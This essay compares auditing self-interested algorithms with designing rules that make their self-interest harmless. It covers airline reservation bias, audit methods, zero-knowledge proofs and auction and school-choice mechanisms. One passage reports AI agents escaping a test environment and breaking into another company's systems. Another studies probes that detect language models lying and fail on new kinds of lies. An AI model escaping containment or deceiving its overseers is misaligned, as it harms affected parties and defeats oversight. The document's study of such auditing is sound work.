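# Auditing algorithms or designing institutions that withstand their self-interest: two approaches to regulation compared

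## Two ways to govern algorithms that serve their operators

Computer programs set prices, trade shares, rank offers for sale and screen job applicants. Each acts for an operator, the firm or person that runs the program and gains from what it does. A self-interested algorithm is one that the operator chose, trained or instructed to raise the operator's payoff, whether or not the program has motives of its own. A government has two broad options for limiting the harm such programs do to other people. It can have someone examine the program and punish any misconduct they find. Or it can set the rules of the market so that a program serving its operator as well as it can does little harm to anyone else. American regulators faced both options in the 1980s, over the computer systems that travel agents used to look up flights.

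### How SABRE ranked flights

American Airlines began working with IBM on computerised reservations in 1951 and launched the resulting system, SABRE, in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could use a SABRE terminal to book seats on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that American's employees then noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best match for the request. A group in the company began to practise what it called "screen science", choosing ranking criteria that favoured American's own flights, such as particular connecting points. The manipulation grew cruder over time, and agents and competitors saw that the top listing was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives.

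United did much the same with its own system, Apollo. In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained one such technique with an invented example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at noon and United has an identical one at 12:25. If United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it ranks Frontier's as a 12:30 departure and lists United's first. The true times still appear, so a moderately alert agent is not deceived. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and such techniques could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent saw only by pressing a button. The court remarked that the advantage seemed small but was apparently worth millions of dollars. Such systems handled 57 percent of all airline tickets by revenue, and agencies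 with 43 percent of the travel-agency business used American's.

According to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), travellers could not police this because they never saw the screen, the agent was short of time, and a customer who later heard of a better flight would probably assume that it had been full.

Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights, with the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system. Sandvig and colleagues, who quote this statement from a secondary source, call the attitude behind it "Crandall's complaint": why would anyone build and run an expensive algorithm that they could not bias in their own favour?

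### What the 1984 rules achieved

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airline economics, responded in July 1984 with rules that forbade airlines that owned reservation systems to bias the displays or charge different airlines different fees. Anyone who asked could also get the current ranking criteria, the weight of each, and the specifications that programmers had used to construct the algorithm. This disclosure duty remained in the last version of the rule, which still appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Display of information* (2012) years after the rule had expired. That version also barred any ranking factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity".

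The rules took effect in November 1984. Four months later, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced that United, American and TWA intended to remove deliberate bias from their displays, which suggests that some bias had remained despite the ban (Dole 1985, *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole on Computerized Reservation Systems*). In 1986 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the rules had reduced the extra revenue that owners drew from bias and other unfair practices. It also found that United and American, which now had to charge every airline the same booking fee, had set fees that raised some airlines' costs by as much as 264 percent on Apollo and 600 percent on SABRE, though some other airlines paid less than before. The owners seem to have used the fees to recover part of the revenue they had lost from display bias. In 1988 the GAO told Congress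 that the systems earned more than a competitive market would have allowed, and that this weakened competition between airlines by raising the costs of those that had to use them.

Bias also persisted. In comments filed in 2003, the Department of Justice reported the system owners' own estimates that bias brought them additional airline revenue in 1988 equal to 9 to 15 percent of the sales made through their systems, or roughly $900 million to $1.5 billion. Listing order was only one source of bias. An owner's seat data usually sat in the same computer as the reservation system, so it was fresher and more reliable than a competitor's, which led agents to favor the owner's flights. GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) called for better monitoring and an end to the remaining biases.

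A more awkward problem was that display criteria could favour an airline without naming it. In the 1990s, when several airlines jointly owned Apollo, its display favoured large network airlines' connecting services over smaller carriers' one-stop flights. An Alaska Airlines one-stop flight from Seattle to Burbank could appear well below connections that left as much as an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated its loss at $15 million a year. The bias was found by tracing where particular flights appeared on the screen, and searching the criteria for airline names would not have revealed it. In the Federal Register (1997), regulators conceded that they had seen no need for stricter display rules at their previous review and that experience had changed their minds. They then required each display either to prefer single-plane flights to connections or to give real weight to total travel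 time.

*Beneficent Bias* (Boudreaux et al., 1992) argued against regulating the systems at all. Opponents of the rules told the Department of Transportation that a flight's position on the screen did not affect bookings, or that a disadvantaged airline could simply buy a better position. The Department replied that the systems' operators plainly wanted to sell bias, and that airlines would pay for it only if they expected it to work, which seems hard to rebut.

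### Whether selling the systems removed the motive

The airlines eventually gave up the systems. American and Sabre separated in March 2000, Cendant took full ownership of Apollo's successor Galileo in October 2001, and three airlines sold a third system, Worldspan, in June 2003. The Department of Justice suggested that the bias rules may have been part of the reason, since a system that cannot favour its owner's flights is worth less to an airline.

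The Department of Transportation concluded that the sales had removed the main basis for regulation. It let most of the rules lapse on 31 January 2004 and the ban on display bias on 31 July 2004. The Department of Justice had advised keeping that ban because an airline could still pay a reservation system to push its competitors down the screen, which the department called "bias buying". An airline that owns a system has both a reason to bias the display and the means to do it. After a sale, the system's new owner has the means but no direct interest in which airline gets the passenger. A payment from an airline would give the new owner a reason to bias the display.

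Evidence suggested the worry was realistic. Sabre and a competing system, Amadeus, had argued in the proceedings that they should be free to sell preferential display. Priceline, an online ticket seller, had agreed with Delta not to sell competitors' seats on flights to or from Atlanta, Delta's hub, and Delta did not need to own Priceline to get that agreement. Five large airlines did own Orbitz, an online agency, yet it had promised unbiased displays and, according to the Department of Transportation, kept the promise. Ownership alone was therefore a poor guide to conduct. The sales removed the owner's motive for bias, but every airline was still as willing to pay for prominence.

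The Department of Transportation accepted most of this. It expected systems to bias their displays if the ban ended at once, but still ended it after six months, counting on the internet to give agents and travellers other places to check. Both departments relied on forecasts, and neither measured how much bias anyone later sold. Twelve years later, the Department of Transportation thought a rule was necessary again, and the Federal Register's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections III* (2016) announced a prohibition on undisclosed bias by airlines and ticket agents. The resulting regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), was still in force in July 2026. It is narrower than the old ban because it lets a flight-search site favour particular airlines if the site displays a notice of this at the top of each page of results.

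### Inspecting the ranking or changing what it can earn

The 1984 rules provided a basis for audits. In an audit, someone other than an algorithm's builders examines the algorithm, its records or its outputs to test it against a stated standard. The rules set the standard that an airline's identity must not affect its place in the list, and their disclosure duty gave outsiders something to examine. Audits take many forms, from reading code to submitting test queries, but all of them change the operator's chance of being caught cheating, not its reasons for cheating.

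The Department of Justice had for years favoured a different kind of remedy, which it called the zero price rule, under which reservation systems would charge airlines nothing. No airline could then pay a system to disadvantage a competitor, and the Department of Justice thought separate rules against bias might become unnecessary. It described this as a "structural rule, which relies on properly-aligned incentives". The Department of Transportation did not adopt it, so its merits remain a matter of argument.

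The zero price rule is an example of institutional design, which means setting the rules of a market or procedure so that the outcome is acceptable when every participant pursues its own interest. Economists call a set of such rules a mechanism if it turns what participants do into an outcome and payments. A reservation system is a mechanism because airlines submit schedules and fares, and the system returns an order of listing and a bill. Designers predict how participants will behave under a mechanism by looking for an equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

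A structural rule can end an equilibrium that is bad for everyone in it. Suppose two airlines each pay a reservation system the same sum for prominence. The payments cancel out, so neither airline moves up the list, but both keep paying because whichever stopped first would lose passengers. Banning the payments ends this equilibrium without anyone having to read the ranking code. Someone still has to check that the money does not return in another form, such as a marketing contract. Structural rules therefore reduce the amount of inspection needed and change what is inspected, but they seldom remove the need for it.

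The airline case does not favour structural remedies in general either. Looking back over twenty years, the Department of Justice judged that the direct prohibitions on bias had largely worked and had not been very hard to enforce, although steady complaints had made them very detailed. The rules that failed were among those meant to weaken the systems' market power over time. Some of these required airlines that owned one system to take part in competing ones, and others limited how long a system could tie a travel agency to a contract. The number of systems fell from six in 1984 to four in 1990, no new firm entered, and most agencies still relied on one system. The firms running the systems devised new ways to lock in agencies faster than the Department of Transportation could revise its rules. Rules meant to change incentives must target the right ones, and these rules apparently did not.

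### The computer scientists' contrast

*A Report on the TCS Visioning Workshop 2020* (Chawla, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) discusses both approaches. Theoretical computer science (TCS) studies the mathematics of what algorithms can do and what resources they need, and the workshop brought more than 76 researchers together online in July 2020 to set out directions for the field. A short passage on auditing identifies two difficulties. First, the audited system is usually a black box controlled by a party the auditor has no reason to trust. Second, the auditor wants to know whether the system's answers are fair or unbiased, which is a property of many answers taken together and cannot be determined from any single one.

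In a later passage on economic institutions, Chawla and colleagues propose an alternative that "can supplement or supplant auditing", which is to design institutions that withstand self-interested behaviour or even benefit from it. They observe that the law ordinarily regulates how participants behave, for example by forbidding discriminatory hiring. When the participants are algorithms, they write, such regulation becomes "problematic, or perhaps even intractable". Their main example is trading programs that profit from price discrepancies before a person can detect them. They expect programs to exploit tax loopholes and manipulate ride-hailing markets in similar ways. They also want regulation to become more robust as algorithms improve, because otherwise participants with better algorithms will exploit the institution and everyone else in it while providing nothing in return.

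Speed and sophistication are separate worries, and neither shows that audits must fail. A supervisor too slow to stop a trade can still examine the records afterwards, so speed is more of a problem for prevention than for detection. The worry about sophistication is that a rule written against known tricks falls behind as operators find new ones. This worry is better founded, and it is older than the algorithms Chawla and colleagues have in mind. Apollo's owners used a few plausible ranking criteria to get round a ban on using airline identity, and the correction took years. The passage takes up about a page of a research agenda, and it supports using institutional design to "supplement" audits far better than using it to "supplant" them. For instance, it mentions discriminatory hiring as conduct that the law forbids, but it doesn't describe a labour market whose rules would keep an employer's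 screening program fair without anyone checking it.

It does offer a precise way to state the aim. Chawla and colleagues propose to judge institutions by their price of anarchy, a measure of how much self-interested behaviour can reduce welfare under given rules. They also want markets that make good use of algorithms that perform well in practice but come with no guarantee.

"Institutional design" could also refer to the design of auditing itself. According to the same report's passage on auditing, research must inform the legal and regulatory frameworks for validating algorithmic decisions. Someone has to decide who may inspect a system, how much access they get, who pays them and what follows from a bad finding. These are institutional choices, but they concern how to inspect, so they belong to the case for auditing. The institutional design that rivals auditing concerns the market or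 procedure in which the algorithm operates: what a participant may do, how the rules turn its actions into results, and what it stands to gain.

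## The case for auditing

Some conduct is wrong whether or not it is profitable, such as an employer's use of a screening program that marks women down. A market rule that made such discrimination unprofitable would probably make it rarer, but it would not help a rejected applicant find out whether the program had treated her unfairly. It also would not stop accidental discrimination by an employer whose program had learned a pattern from old hiring records.

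Other harms affect people who take no part in the market. In 2012 some women who uploaded videos to YouTube found that they could gain viewers, and so advertising revenue, by marking their videos as responses to popular topical ones and showing their cleavage in the preview picture. The uploaders earned money, and the viewers who clicked presumably got something they wanted. Sandvig and colleagues argue that if the practice spread, it would harm public life, because a program that showed pictures of breasts to people interested in politics might breed misogyny and discourage political participation. Nobody had studied whether this happened. Neither the uploaders nor the viewers had much reason to find out, so someone else would have to investigate.

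Auditors can also find harms that nobody foresaw. People who write market rules have to anticipate how participants will misbehave, but an auditor can start from the results and work back to the cause. In 2010, the researcher Edelman reported that Google's own health service always came first in his searches for health terms, although Google had said publicly that it did not hard-code such placements. Google stopped putting its own services first after the finding drew publicity. Apollo's bias against Alaska Airlines was discovered in much the same way.

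Auditing also requires little change from anyone else. A bank under audit keeps lending on its usual terms, and its customers and competitors do not have to change anything. The zero price rule, by contrast, would have ended the reservation systems' income from airlines. This is partly an argument from convenience, but it matters in areas such as hiring, where nobody has yet offered a workable redesign.

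### What an auditor can examine

An audit's reach depends first on the auditor's access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three levels. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its training data. Grey-box access covers the records of a system in use, such as logs, the instructions in force and traces of the actions it took. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside, and is usually all a regulator has when arriving after an incident. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors of the leading AI companies often get only black-box access, and only at the company's discretion.

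The terms of an outside investigation can be narrow even after a serious failure. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, as Goyal, Cen and Ho recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

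Reading a program's code, seemingly the most direct method, can establish, for instance, that the program never takes an applicant's sex as an input. But code seldom contains an explicit instruction to discriminate, and what a program does depends on its data as much as on its code. After the discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what one part of it did, and some tried to find out by feeding data into it. Reddit kept a piece of the code secret because publication also helps spammers. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has proposed giving such code to trusted experts instead of the public, which would keep it from spammers but would not make it easier to interpret.

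Logs record what the program did to actual people. An auditor with a lender's logs can compare approval rates between groups and reconstruct individual decisions. But the auditor cannot tell from a difference in rates alone what caused it, since the groups may also differ in income or debts. The auditor also sees only what the operator chose to record.

An auditor needs only black-box access to query a system, submitting inputs, including ones that no real user would think of, and collecting the answers. Journalists at *The Atlantic* used this method in 2014 to count 76,897 film categories that Netflix's program had generated. The same year, however, Sandvig or one of his colleagues was advised that automated querying of this kind was almost certainly illegal under the American computer crime statute.

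Users can also donate data, such as by installing a browser extension that saves the pages they see. This captures personalised results that an outsider's queries would miss, and it needs no cooperation from the operator. But volunteers may not include enough of the people a program disadvantages, and many will not share records about their health or money. Asking people what they saw is worse, because memory is unreliable. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to pay many users to run specified searches, which gives the researcher some control over the inputs. They found it absurd that this seemed to be lawful when using a program to imitate a user did not.

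### Paired tests

The method best suited to finding the cause of a difference is older than the algorithms. Economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers send out testers who differ in race but present themselves as equally qualified, then compare how landlords treat them. Later researchers applied the idea to jobs by sending employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha. If employers reply to one name more often, the name is the only systematic explanation.

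Written applications removed two weaknesses of the housing tests. Any two human testers differ in more than race, and testers who expect discrimination may behave in ways that provoke it. Software allows an even cleaner comparison, because an auditor can submit the same application twice to the same program and change only one attribute. When researchers do this on an online platform with invented accounts, they call it a sock puppet audit.

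The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, but an audit of a search engine or a lender examines a single company, which has lawyers and a reason to object. Paired tests have always involved deception, and they waste the time of innocent people who never agreed to take part. Researchers have accepted this because the evidence is important and hard to get any other way.

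A paired test changes only the signal of group membership, such as a name, so it misses disparities that come from other traits. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), use the example of a program that scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their résumé shows gaps. If gaps are more common among women, women will get lower scores on average, but changing the name on a résumé will not change its score. Detecting this disparity requires comparing real groups of applicants, which takes far more data.

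### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a program selects two groups at different rates, p₁ and p₂. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of cases needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

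where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two choices. For selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, the bracket is 0.49 and the squared difference is 0.01, so the auditor needs about 385 cases per group. For rates of 5 and 4 percent, the bracket falls to 0.086, but the squared difference falls to 0.0001, and the auditor needs about 6,700. The lower rate is 0.8 times the higher one in both examples, so a rule that looks only at the ratio treats them as equally serious. The second takes more than 17 times as much evidence.

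Audits of rare outcomes, such as selection for a senior job, need either a very large operator or many years of records. A small audit that finds nothing may also be weak evidence of fairness. With 385 cases per group, an auditor would detect a difference between rates of 5 and 4 percent only about one time in ten. Searching widely for unforeseen harms can instead produce false alarms. An auditor who makes 20 separate comparisons on a fair program, each at the 5 percent level, should expect one.

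Paired tests need far fewer cases when the program always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose changing an applicant's sex turns an acceptance into a rejection for one applicant in ten and never does the opposite, so that the acceptance rate falls from 50 to 40 percent. An auditor who tests 29 random pairs then has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one changed decision. If the change affects one applicant in a hundred, 299 pairs are enough. A single repeatable change proves that the attribute can affect the decision, but estimating how often it does takes more pairs.

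### How far black-box access goes

These calculations use only a program's answers. Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor would gain by seeing inside, using 1,650 small programs that they had trained on artificial data to sort cases into two classes. Each had a known fairness gap, meaning the difference between its average predictions for two groups. They trained another program, the probe, to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries and the responses. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and how much information it received about the audited program, from the prediction alone to the values passed between internal layers.

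More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the internal layers by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of internal access makes sense, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the program's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. The audited programs took only five inputs each, so the exact figures may not apply to a commercial system, but the reasoning should.

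Goyal and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish honest replies from deliberate lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the layer closest to the output. With 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer, they reached 0.98. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

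Those scores were for the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds, the average score fell to 0.67 even with full access and the most data. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the results were close to guessing. Seeing inside a model seems to help an auditor recognise lies like those already in the collection, but it helps much less with new kinds. These results also assume that the operator passes on the system's real answers, which an operator with something to hide may not do.

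### Checking a computation without seeing it

Companies usually refuse deeper access on the grounds that it would expose trade secrets or personal data. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. In an interactive proof, a party with a powerful computer (the prover) convinces one with a weak computer (the verifier) that a computation is correct by answering questions that the verifier chooses at random. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. In an audit, the operator is the prover and the auditor is the verifier.

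The sumcheck protocol is a standard method for checking a long sum without adding it up. For example, if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula x + 2y + xy takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 7. Suppose the operator claims that the sum is 8.

- The auditor asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. To support the claim of 8, the operator has to send a false one, such as 4x + 2.
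- The auditor picks a random x, say 10. The false formula gives 42, where the true one gives 32. The operator now has to defend 42 as the sum over y when x is 10. The true formula in y is 12y + 10, whose values add up to 32, so the operator lies again and sends 22y + 10.
- The auditor picks a random y, say 7, and works out the original formula at that one point. The answer is 94. The operator's formula gives 164, so the auditor rejects the claim.

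Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each lie goes undetected only if the auditor happens to pick the crossing point, which is unlikely because real systems pick from an enormous range of numbers. The saving grows with the size of the sum. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of this kind.

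The last step needs a value that depends on the model's secret weights. The operator therefore publishes a commitment beforehand, a short fingerprint of the weights that would reveal any later change to them, and then proves that the value it supplies fits the fingerprint. For operations that are awkward to write as sums, the operator proves that every input and output pair it used is in a table of valid pairs. Further masking hides the intermediate values, and a standard technique derives the random choices from the proof itself, so nobody has to be present to ask the questions.

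A valid proof establishes only the statement it was written to prove. Most current systems prove that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. This prevents an operator from secretly substituting a cheaper model, but it does not show whether the model is fair. For that, the operator has to prove a fairness statistic. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposed zero-knowledge proofs as evidence in compliance audits but listed the fairness of datasets as future work. *ZK-SR117* (2026) then proved the gap between two groups' average outcomes on 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022, in 32 batches that each took under four seconds. The proved gap was within 0.0029 of the true one. A bank could use such a proof to satisfy an examiner without handing over its model or its customers' files, though the proof cannot show that the bank recorded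 the applications truthfully.

### What proofs cost

Checking a proof takes much less time than producing one. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds to produce a proof for a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 12 seconds to check it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the same system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word), according to *DiFR* (2025).

The overhead of such proofs has fallen quickly since. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, whose vendor reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter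 model on one graphics processor. They warn against comparing such figures directly, since the systems differ in hardware, security level and much else. *Sable* (2026) proved a workload of about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds once its software had compiled, but it does not yet hide the model.

Proofs about training still require more computation. Proving one step of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The auditor learns how well the model performs, but not whether the company trained it as it said. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the operations it covers took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

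Song (2026) raises a more basic objection in *FlashProve-Next*. FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas commercial services use approximate decimal arithmetic. The two sometimes give different answers, and an honest provider then cannot produce a proof. Song proposes to prove random samples of the computation that actually ran, within a tolerance for rounding. If half the work is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is one in 2¹⁰⁵, so a cheat is very unlikely to succeed even with 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the default settings tolerate bad work up to just under half the total. Lowering this limit to a tenth makes proofs require about 6.6 times as much computation.

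Proofs may already be affordable for an audit, because the auditor does not need one for every reply. If the operator commits to all its replies as it sends them, the auditor can later pick some at random and demand proofs of only those. Proving 770 replies out of a million, at 90 times the ordinary computing cost, would add about 7 percent to the computing bill. Cheaper alternatives each rely on someone's honesty or on weaker evidence. Secure hardware requires trust in the chip maker, and comparing several providers' answers works only if at least one of them is honest.

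### Requiring simplicity or auditing complexity

A regulator could avoid many of these difficulties by allowing only algorithms simple enough to read. Blattner and colleagues ask when that would be worth the loss of accuracy. In their model, a lender builds a credit score f(x) from an applicant's characteristics x to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator would prefer a somewhat different score, f*(x), perhaps because it also wants a smaller gap between racial groups. Because the regulator cannot take in the whole of a complex score, it sees only a linear regression of the score on a few chosen variables.

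Under a transparency rule, the lender may use only those few variables. The regulator then controls the score completely, but loses whatever part of its ideal score, f*, the variables cannot reproduce. Under an audit rule, the lender may build any score whose summary matches the regulator's target. The lender follows its own preferences on the rest, so the regulator loses whatever part of the disagreement, f − f*, the summary fails to capture. The audit is therefore better for the regulator whenever the disagreement is easier to summarise than the ideal score. This should hold fairly often, since good credit scores are complicated and disagreements are often narrow. Transparency is better if the two parties want very different things in ways that are hard to describe, or if a simple score is nearly as accurate as a complex one.

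Sometimes there is no conflict for an audit to resolve. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic program from a vendor whose typical patients differ from the hospital's, but both want accurate predictions for each kind of patient. A flexible program can serve both groups. If a rule required the program to be simple, improving its accuracy for one group would reduce its accuracy for the other, and the hospital and vendor would disagree about which group to favor.

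The choice of summary matters as much as the decision to audit. In the model, a summary works better if it uses the variables that best explain the disagreement rather than those that best explain the score as a whole. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict which group an applicant belongs to, even if they do little to predict repayment.

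Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They simulated the lender and the regulator, let the complex scores use 518 variables, and limited simple scores and summaries to five. The approval gap below is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants when the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 percent.

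| Credit score | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex score, no rule | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's simple score | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred simple score | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex score, general audit | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex score, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit almost closed the gap and raised the prediction error by about 10 percent. The regulator's preferred simple score raised the error by 22 percent and left a gap of one point. But the simple score had a slightly smaller difference in average scores between the groups (0.035 against 0.040). In a second test, the regulator cared about how well scores would predict defaults in a recession. The complex score under a targeted audit again predicted better than the simple one, in both good times and bad.

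These audits take place after the lender has built its score but before anyone relies on it. Waiting to punish bad results, such as unusually high defaults, would be slower and would not distinguish well between a lender that chose badly and one that was unlucky.

The results depend on a regulator that understands the data, knows where its aims differ from the lender's and can trust the summary it receives. Even the general audit in the credit test used a target that the regulator had set with the approval gap in mind. Neither kind of audit would be likely to find a harm that nobody had thought of. To find one, an auditor has to make open-ended comparisons in logs or donated data, which require large samples and produce false alarms.

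## The case for designing institutions around self-interest

In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume endorsed an old maxim that anyone framing a constitution should follow, that "every man ought to be supposed a knave" with no aim except his private interest. He admitted it was strange that a maxim "false in fact" should hold in politics. He explained that honour restrains individuals but has much less effect on people who act as a group, because a man's own party will approve of whatever serves it. A company is a group of this kind, so the maxim probably fits the operators of algorithms better than it fits people in general.

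Hume judged a plan of government by asking what each part stood to gain, and whether the division of power turned that interest towards the public good. The House of Commons of his day controlled taxation and could have used it to strip the Crown of every power. He thought it held back because the Crown had many offices to give out, which made most members better off under the existing arrangement.

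A designer can follow the maxim without thinking badly of everyone. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), who criticise it, report the usual argument that harm rises more than proportionally as conduct falls further from the ideal, so laws should be strict enough for the worst case even if average conduct is decent. This argument seems especially relevant to algorithms, because a program that exploits a loophole can do so thousands of times a day, and competitors can copy the program.

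Rules designed to withstand self-interest have practical advantages over audits. The regulator doesn't need access to anyone's code, as with the zero price rule proposed for reservation systems. The rules also apply to programs not yet written, whereas an auditor may have to start again each time an operator retrains its model. Under some of these rules, even the cleverest participant has no advantage over an honest one.

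### An auction in which honesty pays

Suppose several advertisers' programs bid for a slot on a web page in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. One advertiser values the slot at $100. The table shows what that advertiser gains from three possible bids, depending on the highest competing bid.

| Highest competing bid | Bid $80 | Bid $100 | Bid $120 |
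|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | Wins, gains $30 | Wins, gains $30 | Wins, gains $30 |
| $90 | Loses, gains nothing | Wins, gains $10 | Wins, gains $10 |
| $110 | Loses, gains nothing | Loses, gains nothing | Wins, loses $10 |

A bid of $100 does at least as well as the others in every row. The operator's bid decides only whether it wins, because the competitors' bids decide the price. If the operator bids its true value, it therefore wins whenever the price is worth paying and loses whenever it is not. Economists call such a mechanism strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can do better by misstating what it wants.

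In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A bidder that bids its full value gains nothing even when it wins, so every bidder has to guess how far below its value to bid. If two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anything from zero to $100, each does best to bid half its value. With ten such bidders, each does best to bid 90 percent of its value.

When bidders differ, a first-price auction can give the item to the bidder who values it less. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, give an example that the economist William Vickrey solved in 1961. One bidder's value can be anything up to $100 and the other's anything up to $200. The weaker bidder faces stiffer competition and so bids more aggressively. If their values are $100 and $150, they bid about $67 and $57 under Vickrey's solution, and the weaker bidder wins.

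A program that predicts competitors' bids well will earn more in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction those predictions are worthless, so operators have no reason to pay for them. The auctioneer still needs watching, because an auctioneer who sees bids of $100 and $70 could invent a bid of $99 and charge the winner $99. But one audit of the auctioneer's records replaces an audit of every bidder's program.

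### How Boston stopped rewarding strategic parents

The same idea has changed how cities assign children to schools. In Boston, families ranked up to five public schools. Each school gave priority to some applicants, such as siblings of current pupils and, for half the seats, children who lived within walking distance. A lottery broke ties. Under the procedure that economists call the Boston mechanism, each school first gave its seats to students who had ranked it first, in order of priority, and only then considered students who had ranked it second, and so on.

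Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla apply to three schools, Oak, Elm and Pine, each with one seat. Ana and Ben both want Oak most, then Elm, then Pine. Carla wants Elm most and Pine next. Ben has priority at Oak, and Ana has priority at Elm. In the first round Ben gets Oak and Carla gets Elm. Elm is now full, so Ana ends up at Pine despite her priority at Elm. She would have got Elm if she had falsely ranked it first.

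Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that some families understood this very well. A parents' group in the city's West Zone advised its members to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one, and the school department suggested in its own guide that families consider less popular schools. The Lyndon, an elementary school with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 applicants but the second choice of only 45.

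Other families made the avoidable mistake of ranking second a school with more first-choice applicants than seats, which is always a waste. Of 15,135 students in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 ranked two such schools first and second. Of these, 782 got no place, and 63 of them would have got one just by deleting the wasted choice. That number is small, but it covers only one mistake, which the researchers chose because they could identify it without knowing what families really wanted. The mistake was common at schools that admitted pupils from the whole city, whose applicants had no neighbourhood group to advise them. The Timilty middle school had 263 places and 618 first-choice applicants, and another 536 students ranked it second with no chance of getting in.

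In July 2005 the city voted to adopt deferred acceptance, a procedure in which schools accept students only provisionally until the end. Ana applies to Oak, loses to Ben and then applies to Elm. Elm has provisionally accepted Carla, but Ana has priority, so Elm takes Ana and Carla moves on to Pine. Ana loses nothing by asking for Oak first, and the mechanism is strategy-proof for students. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, told the school committee that such a procedure "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. A good forecasting program would have given a family the same kind of advantage that the West Zone parents had under the old mechanism, and probably a larger one, but forecasting doesn't help under deferred acceptance.

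The change had drawbacks. Carla does worse under the new procedure, because no mechanism can create more seats at Elm. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reran the 2001–02 elementary school applications, 73.7 percent of students got their stated first choice under deferred acceptance, against 77.9 percent under the Boston mechanism. The higher figure is misleading because some of those first choices were schools that families had picked because they were safe. The city also had to choose between two strategy-proof procedures. The alternative, top trading cycles, would have let students swap their priorities at different schools, so that no further exchange of places could benefit everyone involved. Payzant thought that a priority earned by having a sibling at a school should not be tradable, a judgment he could not derive from game theory.

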